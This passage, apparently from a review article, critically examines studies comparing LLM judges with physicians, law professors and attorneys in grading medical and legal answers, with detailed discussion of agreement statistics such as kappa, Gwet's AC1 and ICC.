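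To find the source of the disagreement, the researchers first divided the variation in the labels. Differences in how lenient physicians were accounted for 2.4 percent, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent was specific to individual items.

This remainder, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise in how physicians judge particular items, must also include real differences between replies. If one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians may notice, and the labels will vary even though the physicians agree. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the remainder comes from such differences. With two yes-or-no labels per item, the variance within items is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. Disagreement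 therefore makes up about 60 percent of all the variation, which leaves roughly 20 of the 81.8 points for differences between replies that physicians agree about.

The researchers also modeled disagreement directly, and there the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation. Almost nothing else they tried helped to predict which items physicians would dispute:

- **Specialty.** None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference. Physicians also did not agree more within their own specialty, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the items they had labeled, so this test was weak.
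- **Unusual physicians.** Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.
- **Surface features.** A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion had an AUC of 0.58. This is the chance that it ranks a random disputed item above a random undisputed one, so 0.5 is guessing. Models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

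Disputes were more common when information was missing. For 8,526 items, physicians had already used a separate group process to classify the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. When the conversation left out relevant details or was ambiguously worded, physicians disputed 28.0 percent of items, compared with 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the right answer is unsettled even with all the facts, they disputed 13.4 percent, about the same as with no uncertainty.

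This result is surprising and useful, because a test designer can add a patient's age or medications to a conversation but cannot settle an open medical question. But it explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The comparison may also partly reflect the criteria, since conversations that lack details probably have more criteria about whether the reply asks for them, and physicians disagree most on the context-seeking theme anyway.

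Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular, as they acknowledge. They used the same labels to measure both disagreement and a reply's quality, which they defined as its share of "met" labels. Physicians cannot have disagreed about a reply with only "met" labels, and the most disagreement is possible when half the labels are "met". When they excluded the item being assessed from the quality calculation, quality explained 3.0 percent of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3 percent. The corrected measure still relies on labels from related items, so some circularity may remain.

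### The highest score a grader could get

If two physicians disagree about an item, the grader can match only one of them. The table shows how this affects graders' scores on 100 hypothetical items, each labeled by two physicians. Both physicians say "met" on 66 items, both say "not met" on 12, and they split on 22. These numbers are close to the HealthBench data. The scores compare each grader's verdicts with both physicians' labels.

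| Grader | Agreement (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 77 | 0.44 |
| The other physician | 78 | 0.69 |
| Right on undisputed items, "met" on disputed ones | 89 | 0.81 |
| Right on undisputed items, "not met" on disputed ones | 89 | 0.87 |

GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 is slightly above a second physician's score, which fits the finding that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Disagreement among physicians alone would allow a macro-F1 above 0.8, so GPT-4.1 must also be contradicting physicians on many items where they agree. The table therefore doesn't support Borgohain and Mariathas's suggestion that this disagreement, more than any weakness of the model, keeps the score at 0.709.

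Results for undisputed items confirm that graders do this. No grader in Ren's comparison scored above 0.74 on them, where a perfect grader would score 1. Han and Kim tested a newer panel of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They compared the panel's majority vote with the physicians' majority and excluded ties, which removes almost all disputed items. The panel's macro-F1 was 0.681, but only 0.619 with HealthBench's official grader prompt. The judges ran with little or no reasoning and three of them were small models, so this is not the best that current models can do. Still, the problem remained after more than a year of progress in models.

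Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the five criteria that the judges disagreed about most. Agreement with physicians went from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop that could be chance. The five criteria applied to only 15 percent of the items, which left little room for improvement. But on a set of news summaries, the same procedure made the judges agree more with each other and no more with the human experts. A clearer criterion helps only if it matches what the experts meant, which a model can only guess without seeing their labels.

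### Japanese and Chinese versions

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Their check, unlike OpenAI's, covers criteria written for particular conversations. Two physicians judged one model's reply in each consultation and agreed on 75.6 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.512. A group that included physicians then settled their disagreements to produce a reference. The two physicians' raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but kappa was higher because the verdicts were split almost evenly between "met" and "not met".

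The nine grader setups tested had a macro-F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the settled reference. The researchers point out that all nine beat the 0.756 between physicians, but this comparison favors the graders, as a comparison with a majority vote does. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same reference, though their own verdicts contributed to it.

If physicians' errors are independent, two who agree 75.6 percent of the time would each be right about 86 percent of the time. If the settled reference is correct, the best grader was right about 85 percent of the time, roughly as accurate as one physician. The other graders were somewhat less accurate.

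The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, running without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, at 0.850, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly worse with reasoning on. All nine setups gave lower scores than the reference did. On the 52 consultations for which the original HealthBench labels were also available, graders working in English had a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 between physicians. The higher scores in the Japanese study are therefore probably due in large part to the settled reference and to criteria that physicians had just revised.

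Some of the original criteria needed the revision. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, and another took away 10 for recommending this without consulting her psychiatrist. Other criteria suited only one country. When a user reported acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The reply scored 0.84 under the Japanese criteria and 0.51 under a direct translation of the originals, which required Brazilian emergency numbers. A grader can therefore apply a criterion exactly as written and still give a score that a local physician would reject.

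ClinConsensus is larger, with 2,500 Chinese cases and 30 criteria for each. Its developers work at Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, labeled the same 82,500 items from 11 models' replies to 250 cases. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772. The table compares three graders with each group.

| Grader | Macro-F1, group of 90 | Macro-F1, group of 45 | Average |
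|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

An untrained model with 8 billion parameters did as well as the much more capable GPT-5.1. One reason is that GPT-5.1 was strict. It marked 36.9 percent of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 percent. GPT-5 on HealthBench and GPT-6.1-Sol in the Japanese study were also strict. These models may read the criteria more literally than physicians do, and physicians may give a reply credit for things it only implies. Physicians may also sometimes overlook omissions that the models catch.

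Training on about 52,000 physician verdicts made the small model agree with each group more than the two groups agreed with each other. The model may have become more accurate than a single physician, or it may have learned habits that physicians share.

The ClinConsensus data also offer some evidence, beyond the pass rate, that borderline replies cause disputes. Macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.837 for replies by DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. Zheng and colleagues found that the replies physicians disagreed about were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

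### How much depends on the criteria

Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are narrow and tied to evidence. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians broke each expected answer into small criteria and linked every medical claim to a source passage. On 1,296 items, the automated grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority of three physicians. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two and a fourth settled any disagreements.

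Both the grader and the physicians did best on clinical calculations (0.968 and 0.962) and worst on whether a reply had applied the evidence correctly to the patient (0.848 and 0.801). All the replies came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and nobody has graded the same replies with HealthBench-style criteria. The results are consistent with specific criteria making grading easier, but other differences between the tests could also have contributed.

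DeLucia and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 mini to judge, without physicians' criteria, whether replies to patients left out important information. Part of their test used HealthBench, but the verdicts attributed to clinicians there came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria, so that part provides little evidence of how well the judges agree with physicians. The better evidence comes from 540 replies to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, which clinicians themselves had reviewed for omissions.

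The judges' AUC for telling which of these replies were complete was between 0.49 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Neither examples of clinicians' verdicts nor a model-written checklist for each question helped much. Across both datasets, when a judge and the reference agreed that a reply was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted the reply to warn a pregnant user about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge listed general safety advice and a mention of preeclampsia as missing. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90 percent of the incomplete replies would still have to read at least 90 percent of all replies.

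## Clinical questions and hospital documents in two German studies

Two German research groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about model judges in medicine. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested nine judges on whether short answers to exam questions were right. The best judge agreed with a panel of physicians almost as well as the physicians themselves did. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), at University Hospital Essen, tested judges on how good clinical documents were. They concluded in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that judges are not a safe substitute for experts.

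### Short answers to exam questions

Philipp and colleagues built their test, MedQADE, from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Each card has one missing term, such as the name of a hormone. Five language models filled the gaps in 3,800 cards. For four in five of these cards, no model reproduced the printed answer word for word, so raters usually had to compare meanings, not just spelling.

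Ten physicians and nine model judges marked answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. They all saw the card's own answer. For example, if that answer was vitamin K, "phylloquinone" was correct because it is the vitamin's chemical name, but "fat-soluble vitamins" was too vague.

The agreement figures come from a core of 200 cards that all ten physicians rated. Two physicians agreed on 84.1 percent of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. But the researchers compared each judge with the majority of the physicians, so they needed a comparable human figure. They used a leave-one-out comparison, measuring how well each physician matched the majority verdict of the other nine and averaging the results.

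By this method, a physician matched the majority on 88.3 percent of answers (κ = 0.709). Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, matched it on 87.8 percent (κ = 0.694). GPT-5.4 Mini came second with a kappa of 0.616, and the other seven judges ranged from 0.602 down to 0.327 for Gemma 3 4B. Compared with the physician's 0.709, Gemini 3 Flash is about level and GPT-5.4 Mini is probably worse. Using the kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians instead would make GPT-5.4 Mini look as good as a physician and Gemini 3 Flash clearly better. With only 200 cards, the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Flash's kappa is 0.62 to 0.75.

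### Abstention and favor toward related models

The physicians abstained more often on harder cards. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers in the easiest group and 13.7 percent in the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each, and five other judges abstained at most 0.51 percent of the time. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4 and 4.2 percent, and their abstentions had little relation to difficulty.

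The instructions may partly explain this, since they reserved abstention for raters without the necessary medical expertise, and the prompt had just told the judges that they were medical experts. A judge that never abstains gives physicians no indication of which verdicts to check. The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so the physicians could skip answers they were unsure of, while Gemini 3 Flash rated everything. This makes its near tie with the physicians slightly more impressive.

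Five of the judges had also written answers. To look for favoritism, Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than the other families' judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4.4 points less often. In five of six pairings, judges also favored answers from other models in their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

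Because everyone rated the same answers, differences in answer quality cannot explain these gaps. General leniency could, since a judge that accepts too many answers from every model will also accept too many of its own. Separating general leniency from self-preference would require subtracting the judge's leniency toward unrelated models. Whatever the cause, a bias of this size could double or erase the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which answered 66.0 percent and 56.6 percent of cards correctly by the physicians' verdicts.

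### Gwet's coefficient

The Essen group measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For verdicts without an order, it is called AC1:

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible verdicts, and πₖ is the share of items that receive verdict k, averaged over the raters. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this pₑ cannot exceed 0.5. This pₑ also shrinks when one verdict dominates, whereas kappa's pₑ grows.

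Gwet's coefficient can be high when kappa is low, even for a judge that never rejects an answer. In the earlier example, the physician and the judge each accept 90 percent of answers and agree on 88 percent. Their pₑ is now 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.85, whereas kappa was 0.33. The program that accepts every answer unread agrees with the physician 90 percent of the time. The average share of "acceptable" is then 95 percent, so AC1 is 0.89, whereas kappa was 0.

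The same gap appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against comparing the two statistics and against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, although Pakull and colleagues use them that way.

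The Bloomberg team used AC2, the version for ordered scales. With the weights used in Essen, a judge that is one point off on a five-point scale gets 15/16 of the credit.

### Scoring, comparing and checking hospital documents

European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies, so Pakull and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The six judges were two versions of Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, MedGemma 27B and Magistral Small. Each received the clinicians' criteria alone, with detailed rules, or with example judgments. Another setup used the majority vote of three models.

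The table gives Gwet's coefficient averaged over criteria, from the worst judge setup to the best. The judges' figures measure agreement with the clinicians' consensus, which is easier to agree with than a single clinician.

| Documents | Task | Judge and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria | 0.62–0.87 | 0.96 |
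| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score ten criteria | 0.69–0.86 | 0.80 on the eight five-point criteria |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Pick the better one on five criteria | 0.20–0.50 | 0.78 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Flag errors | 0.52–0.88 | 0.89 |

In the scoring tasks, agreement depended heavily on the criterion and the documents. Every judge was off by more than a point on average when scoring whether a report summary was succinct, but the judges had no trouble with this criterion on nursing summaries. Averaged over criteria, every judge's error on the reports was significantly larger than the clinicians' benchmark of 0.53 points, while most judges were indistinguishable from the benchmark of 0.82 on nursing summaries. The judges were consistently bad at judging whether a nursing summary was accurate, with AC2 between 0.45 and 0.68.

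Adding the detailed rules from the clinicians' training material increased every model's scoring error, while adding examples reduced it for three of the six models. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override a model's existing understanding of words such as "thorough", while examples refine it. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that a more detailed rubric does not always make a judge more accurate.

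Two oncologists had marked errors in the letters, and a section counted as faulty if either found a major or critical one. The judges caught from 13 percent (MedGemma) to 90 percent (the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning) of the faulty sections. The judge that caught the most had the lowest AC1, 0.52, because it raised so many false alarms.

The margin of error on the 90 percent suggests that roughly 90 of the 710 sections contained a serious error. If so, that judge must have flagged about 40 percent of the sections, and around 70 percent of its flags were on sections without a serious error. A judge that flagged nothing would have had an AC1 of about 0.85, about the same as the median judge. Even with the false alarms, clinicians would save time by reading only the flagged sections, and they would find 90 percent of the serious errors. The judges that looked for omissions in replies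 to patients would not have saved them time in this way.

### Order effects and model-written text

Agreement was weakest for the discharge summaries, where each pair consisted of one summary by a clinician and one by Qwen3-235B. AC1 between judges and clinicians ranged from −0.06 to 0.39 on which summary was more complete, compared with 0.51 among the clinicians. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.81 on which summary read as human-written, compared with 0.93 among the clinicians.

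Some of this comes from the order of the texts. Reversing the order changed 17 to 34 percent of a judge's choices, close to the range that Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo. All the judges matched the clinicians less often when the human-written summary came second. The match rate fell from 54 to 30 percent for MedGemma, but only from 50 to 48 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

A judge that changes its choice when the order of the texts is reversed has picked the same position twice and each text once. This shows a preference for a position, here the first, but not for either text. The changed choices therefore don't support Pakull and colleagues' further conclusion that all the judges preferred model-written text, which they based on those choices going mostly toward the model's summary.

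Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of position. MedGemma and Magistral Small then matched the clinicians about 42 percent of the time, and gpt-oss-120b 49 percent. Random choices would match about half the time. Because the clinicians nearly always preferred the human-written summary, MedGemma and Magistral Small seem to lean somewhat toward model-written text, while gpt-oss-120b shows no clear preference. With example judgments in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written summary in 66.3 percent of comparisons, against 84.6 percent for the clinicians. A bias toward model-written text could explain that difference, but so could random errors, which pull any lopsided result toward 50 percent.

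### Replacing the clinicians with a judge

Pakull and colleagues ran a replacement test because agreement coefficients don't show what would happen if a hospital used a judge. They picked a well-performing judge for each task and counted how many of the clinicians' consensus decisions would change. They used gpt-oss-120b with examples for scoring and comparing, and Qwen3-235B with detailed rules for finding errors.

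- **Scores.** The judge gave a different score in 57.2 percent of cases.
- **Comparisons.** It picked a different winner in 41.7 percent of cases, ranging from 22.9 percent on which summary read as human-written to 54.3 percent on clinical utility.
- **Errors.** It missed 10.2 percent of the faulty sections.

The first two figures lack a human baseline because the test never replaces the panel with a single clinician, which would also change many decisions. The clinicians' benchmarks of 0.53 and 0.82 points suggest that one clinician often gives a different score from the panel. MedQADE does have a human baseline. Replacing its panel with Gemini 3 Flash would change 12.2 percent of verdicts, and replacing it with one physician would change 11.7 percent. The figure for comparisons also comes from only 35 pairs, with a margin of error from 27 to 58 percent.

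The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. On report summaries, gpt-oss-120b rated succinctness too high by 1.31 points on average and accuracy by 0.66. It rated thoroughness too low on both reports and nursing summaries, by 0.48 and 1.05 points. A clinician relying on these scores would think the report summaries were more succinct and accurate than the panel did. Inflating every system's scores equally would not change their ranking, but penalizing summaries that the judge wrongly considers incomplete could favor systems that write long ones.

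The study also reports that the judges' scores diverged most from the clinicians' where the clinicians agreed most. This result depends on the measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions of scores, so it does not necessarily mean that the judges did worst on what should be the clearest cases. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no score in common. If a judge always gives a 5 and all the clinicians give a 4, the divergence is 1. If half the clinicians give a 4 and half a 5, it is only 0.31, although the judge's scores are the same.

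Pakull and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is stricter when clinicians agree, but they still interpret the pattern as a sign that judges drift toward average scores. Measured in points, the judges' errors were slightly smaller when clinicians agreed more. Judges were also more accurate in the pairwise comparisons when a clear majority of clinicians agreed than when clinicians were divided. The pattern does show that judges can be wrong even when clinicians are unanimous, as the HealthBench graders' mistakes on undisputed items also showed.

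### Two American studies of clinical text

The Essen study adapted its scoring criteria from the PDSQI-9, a nine-item form for rating summaries of patient records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the original form and reached a much more favorable conclusion about model judges. Seven physicians rated summaries of three to five earlier visits per patient. On 40 test summaries, the median of seven runs of OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.818 with the physicians' median. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

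An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The version used here describes the average of the two sets of scores, which is more reliable than either set alone. An ICC of 0.818 for the average corresponds to 0.818 / (2 − 0.818) = 0.69 for a single set. This version also ignores any constant difference between the judge's scores and the physicians'. Mixtral 8×22B had a slightly higher ICC than GPT-4o, 0.733 against 0.730, although its scores were typically a point higher than the physicians'. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes such a shift, was 0.43 for Mixtral and 0.57 for GPT-4o. When o3-mini's scores differed from the physicians', they too were usually a point higher.

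The researchers also replaced each physician in turn with o3-mini, and the panel's ICC did not change significantly. This test is much less demanding than the replacement test in Essen, because six of the seven raters stay the same.

MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, uses a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to score free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury's scores, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers, with at least two clinicians per answer. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), acknowledges that 0.47 may look modest but emphasizes that clinicians agree with each other no better.

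These data cannot establish that the jury is as good as a clinician. The margin of error for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury was compared with the clinicians' average, which gave it an advantage. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, reached 0.44, so the same reasoning would make it as good as a clinician too. The jury's ICC was lower than the clinicians' on 31 clinical notes (0.31 versus 0.46) but higher on 25 answers to patients' questions (0.63 versus 0.52).

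### Why the verdicts differ

One possible explanation is that the Essen group used weaker models. Judge quality matters, since kappa in MedQADE ranged from 0.33 to 0.69 on the same answers. But MedQADE's best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is a fast, inexpensive model rather than a frontier one, and it ran with minimal reasoning. Whether a model is open-weight doesn't seem to matter much either. In the PDSQI-9 study, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o, and o3-mini's AC2 of 0.83 is within the range of the Essen judges on report summaries. The PDSQI-9 and Essen groups found similar agreement but drew different conclusions from it, partly because the Essen clinicians agreed so closely with each other on those reports. Nobody has run a leading closed model on the Essen documents, so a stronger judge might do considerably better there.

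Correctness may also be easier to judge than quality. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had a jury of ten models check whether clinical summaries contained particular key facts. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In a study described in *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight judges rated answers to patients' questions. They matched the experts 98 percent of the time on whether an answer fit the scientific consensus, 68 percent on whether something was missing and 49 percent on empathy. The 98 percent overstates the judges' ability, since nearly all the answers did fit the consensus, but the difference is large.

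The Essen judges, however, did poorly at assessing the accuracy of nursing summaries, even though accuracy is a matter of correctness. They had to find the relevant facts in a patient's records themselves, whereas the judge in MedQADE was given the right answer and the one in MedFactEval was told which facts to look for. Having an answer or specific facts to check against probably helps a judge more than the question being factual.

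Text length by itself seems to matter less. The PDSQI-9 judges typically received almost 5,000 words of instructions, notes and summary, and o3-mini still agreed fairly well with the physicians. MedHELM's jury did worse on clinical notes than on answers to patients, but there were so few items that the difference could easily be due to chance.

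## Legal answers and legal work products

Model judges of medical answers did best when they had a right answer to check against. Many legal questions have no such answer, because two lawyers can argue well for opposite conclusions. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, therefore asked professors of contract law which of two answers they would rather give a student. A model judge, Llama 4 Maverick, predicted the professors' majority choice as often as the best-matching professor did. This is weaker evidence for model judges in law than it looks, because a judge with no legal knowledge might have done just as well by preferring model-written answers.

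### Sixteen professors and two models

The sixteen professors came from fourteen US law schools and all taught from the same casebook. They submitted questions that students ask after class, and the researchers kept 40, with ten each on specific cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts and policy. In one hypothetical, a person offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and tries to revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway there.

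Each professor answered ten questions that others had written, taking about three minutes for each and normally doing no research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that could look things up in the casebook, answered the same questions at a similar length.

The professors then compared pairs of answers 2,918 times without knowing who had written them, and had to pick a winner each time. Every pair included at least one model's answer. The models won 75 percent of the comparisons with professors' answers, and every professor preferred the models' answers in at least 56 percent of cases. The professors flagged the average professor's answers as harmful to learning 12 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the models' answers.

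The time limit probably helped the models, since three minutes is enough for a typical office-hours reply but not for a professor's best work. It also made many pairs lopsided, and on MT-Bench judges and humans agreed most on lopsided pairs.

### Testing Maverick against the other professors

Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank more models than those whose answers the professors had time to read. Before using Maverick for this, they compared its choices with the professors'. They instructed Maverick to act as an experienced contracts professor, to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a beginner, and to ignore any clues about whether a human or a model had written an answer.

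The test, described in an appendix, was a leave-one-out comparison like the one in MedQADE, on 754 distinct pairs of answers. The researchers counted how often each professor agreed with the majority of the others who had judged the same pair, and how often Maverick agreed with that majority. They dropped about 14 percent of the pairs because the other professors tied or nobody else had voted.

Neither the professor nor Maverick contributed to this reference, so the comparison was fair to both. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the best-matching professor and more often than most of the others. Salinas and colleagues show these rates only in a chart, without giving the numbers. The reference was fairly noisy because the professors cast fewer than four votes per pair on average, so the majority was often two or three people.

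### A judge that always picks the model

Suppose a judge picks the model's answer whenever the other answer is a professor's. It would agree with a single professor's vote on about three in four of these pairs. It would match the majority even more often, because voting cancels some of the individual dissent. If three professors each pick the model with probability 0.75, independently of one another, their majority picks it with probability

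0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

A fourth professor with the same habits would match that majority with probability 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.67. The rule would therefore match the majority 17 percentage points more often than the professor, without using any knowledge of contract law.

The real professors agreed with each other slightly more than this calculation assumes. When comparing a Gemini answer with a professor's, two professors agreed about 77 percent of the time for policy questions, 68 percent for cases and statutes, and 65 percent for both doctrine and hypotheticals. The average is 69 percent, while independent voters who each pick the model three times in four would agree 62.5 percent of the time. If the model's chance of winning varies from pair to pair, following a beta distribution with just enough spread to produce 69 percent agreement, the rule matches the majority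 of three about 81 percent of the time, and a professor matches that majority about 72 percent of the time.

Matching the best professor therefore doesn't show that Maverick can tell good legal answers from bad ones. The published figures don't rule out the simpler explanation that it favors model answers over professors' answers. They include no score for a rule that always picks the model's answer, and they don't separate pairs with a professor's answer from pairs of two model answers. The rule can't choose between two model answers, but the professors preferred Gemini to NotebookLM about 60 percent of the time, so always picking Gemini in those pairs would also do better than guessing.

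Maverick was not told who had written each answer, so it could follow the rule only by recognizing or favoring the way models write. This is plausible because two of the judges in the Essen study seemed to favor model-written text. A preference for longer answers could have a similar effect. The professors chose longer answers more often, and length was the strongest predictor among the style features that Salinas and colleagues measured. These features did not fully explain the professors' preference for the models' answers, but nobody has done the same analysis for Maverick's choices.

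The researchers could settle much of this with the existing votes. The majority must have preferred the professor's answer on some pairs, perhaps a fifth of them, and the rule gets all of those wrong. If Maverick got many of them right without picking weak human answers elsewhere, it would be doing more than following the rule. The researchers could also check whether Maverick ranks the individual professors as their colleagues did. The professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3 to 51 percent, but Maverick's published ranking combines all the professors into one entry.

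### Whether the professors share a standard

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors' agreement reflects a shared professional standard and not just a shared preference for the models. Their main test cannot support this. For each pair of answers, they compare the observed agreement with a minimum of |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of professors who chose the model, and they interpret any excess as a sign of common criteria. But both figures come from the same votes. If K professors vote on a pair and m of them are in the minority, the excess is

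2m(m − 1) / (K(K − 1)).

The excess of agreement over the minimum is never negative, and for a given number of voters it is largest when they are evenly split. If four professors vote two against two, only two of the six possible pairs agree, so agreement is 33 percent and the minimum is 0. If all four vote the same way, both figures are 100 percent and there is no excess. The test therefore produces the most evidence of a shared standard when the professors disagree most.

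Chance agreement is a better comparison. Using the 62.5 percent from above, kappa between professors is roughly 0.17 overall, 0.39 for policy questions, 0.15 for cases and statutes, and 0.07 for doctrine and hypotheticals. The high figure for policy questions is odd, since they are the least likely to have a settled answer, but there were only ten questions of each kind.

The range of win rates is better evidence for a shared standard. If the professors had nothing in common except a preference for the models, each of their colleagues should have won about a quarter of the time. But some almost never won, and one won about half the time. So a good judge could learn more than the preference for models.

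Maverick then judged 42,652 comparisons between models and professors or between different models. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last. If Maverick favors model-written text, the professors would come last whatever the quality of their answers. The order of the models depends on comparisons between models, and the professors had judged only one such matchup, Gemini 2.5 Pro against NotebookLM. Maverick agreed with them that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better. It ranked the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped tuning its models for education, but Maverick's ranking could also be wrong.

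### Attorneys and model graders on commercial legal work

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), from researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, uses only model-written responses, so a judge gains nothing from recognizing a model's writing. The researchers took 30 tasks from Harvey's collection of commercial legal work, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor or outlining a reply to an opponent's arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three quality levels, which the researchers called intermediate, good and excellent. They set the level by changing the part of the prompt that told Claude how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to aim for.

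The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney took three outputs, one from each level, and either scored them against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. At $1,000 an hour, the attorneys' time would have cost about $242,000. The median time was 4.7 minutes to score an output and 1.9 minutes to compare a pair.

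For each task, the researchers combined all the attorneys' judgments into one ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order. With three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1 (the intended order), 0.5 (two neighboring levels swapped), −0.5 or −1 (the reverse order). Random rankings average 0. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini then graded the same material. The table gives averages over the 30 tasks.

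| Grader | Method | Correlation with the intended order | Correlation with the attorneys' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | Comparison | 0.908 | – |
| Attorneys | Rubric | 0.150 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Comparison | 0.421 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | Rubric | −0.250 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Comparison | not given | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rubric | not given | 0.242 |

The attorneys ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one in 29 of 30 tasks when comparing outputs, but in only 17 when using rubrics, close to the 15 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that comparison captures aspects of legal quality that a rubric misses. Alternatively, the excellent versions may have been more polished but contained few additional points that the rubrics reward. In that case, the rubrics would have measured a real aspect of quality, but not the one the researchers varied. The researchers also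 acknowledge that the prompts may have left stylistic traces of the quality level, which a grader could notice without assessing the law.

GPT-5.4 also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but still did much worse than the attorneys. It ranked good above intermediate in 26 tasks and excellent above good in 17, compared with only 7 for excellent above good when it used rubrics. The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order best on litigation tasks (0.964, against 0.858 on transactions), while GPT-5.4 did much worse on litigation (0.224) than on transactions (0.594).

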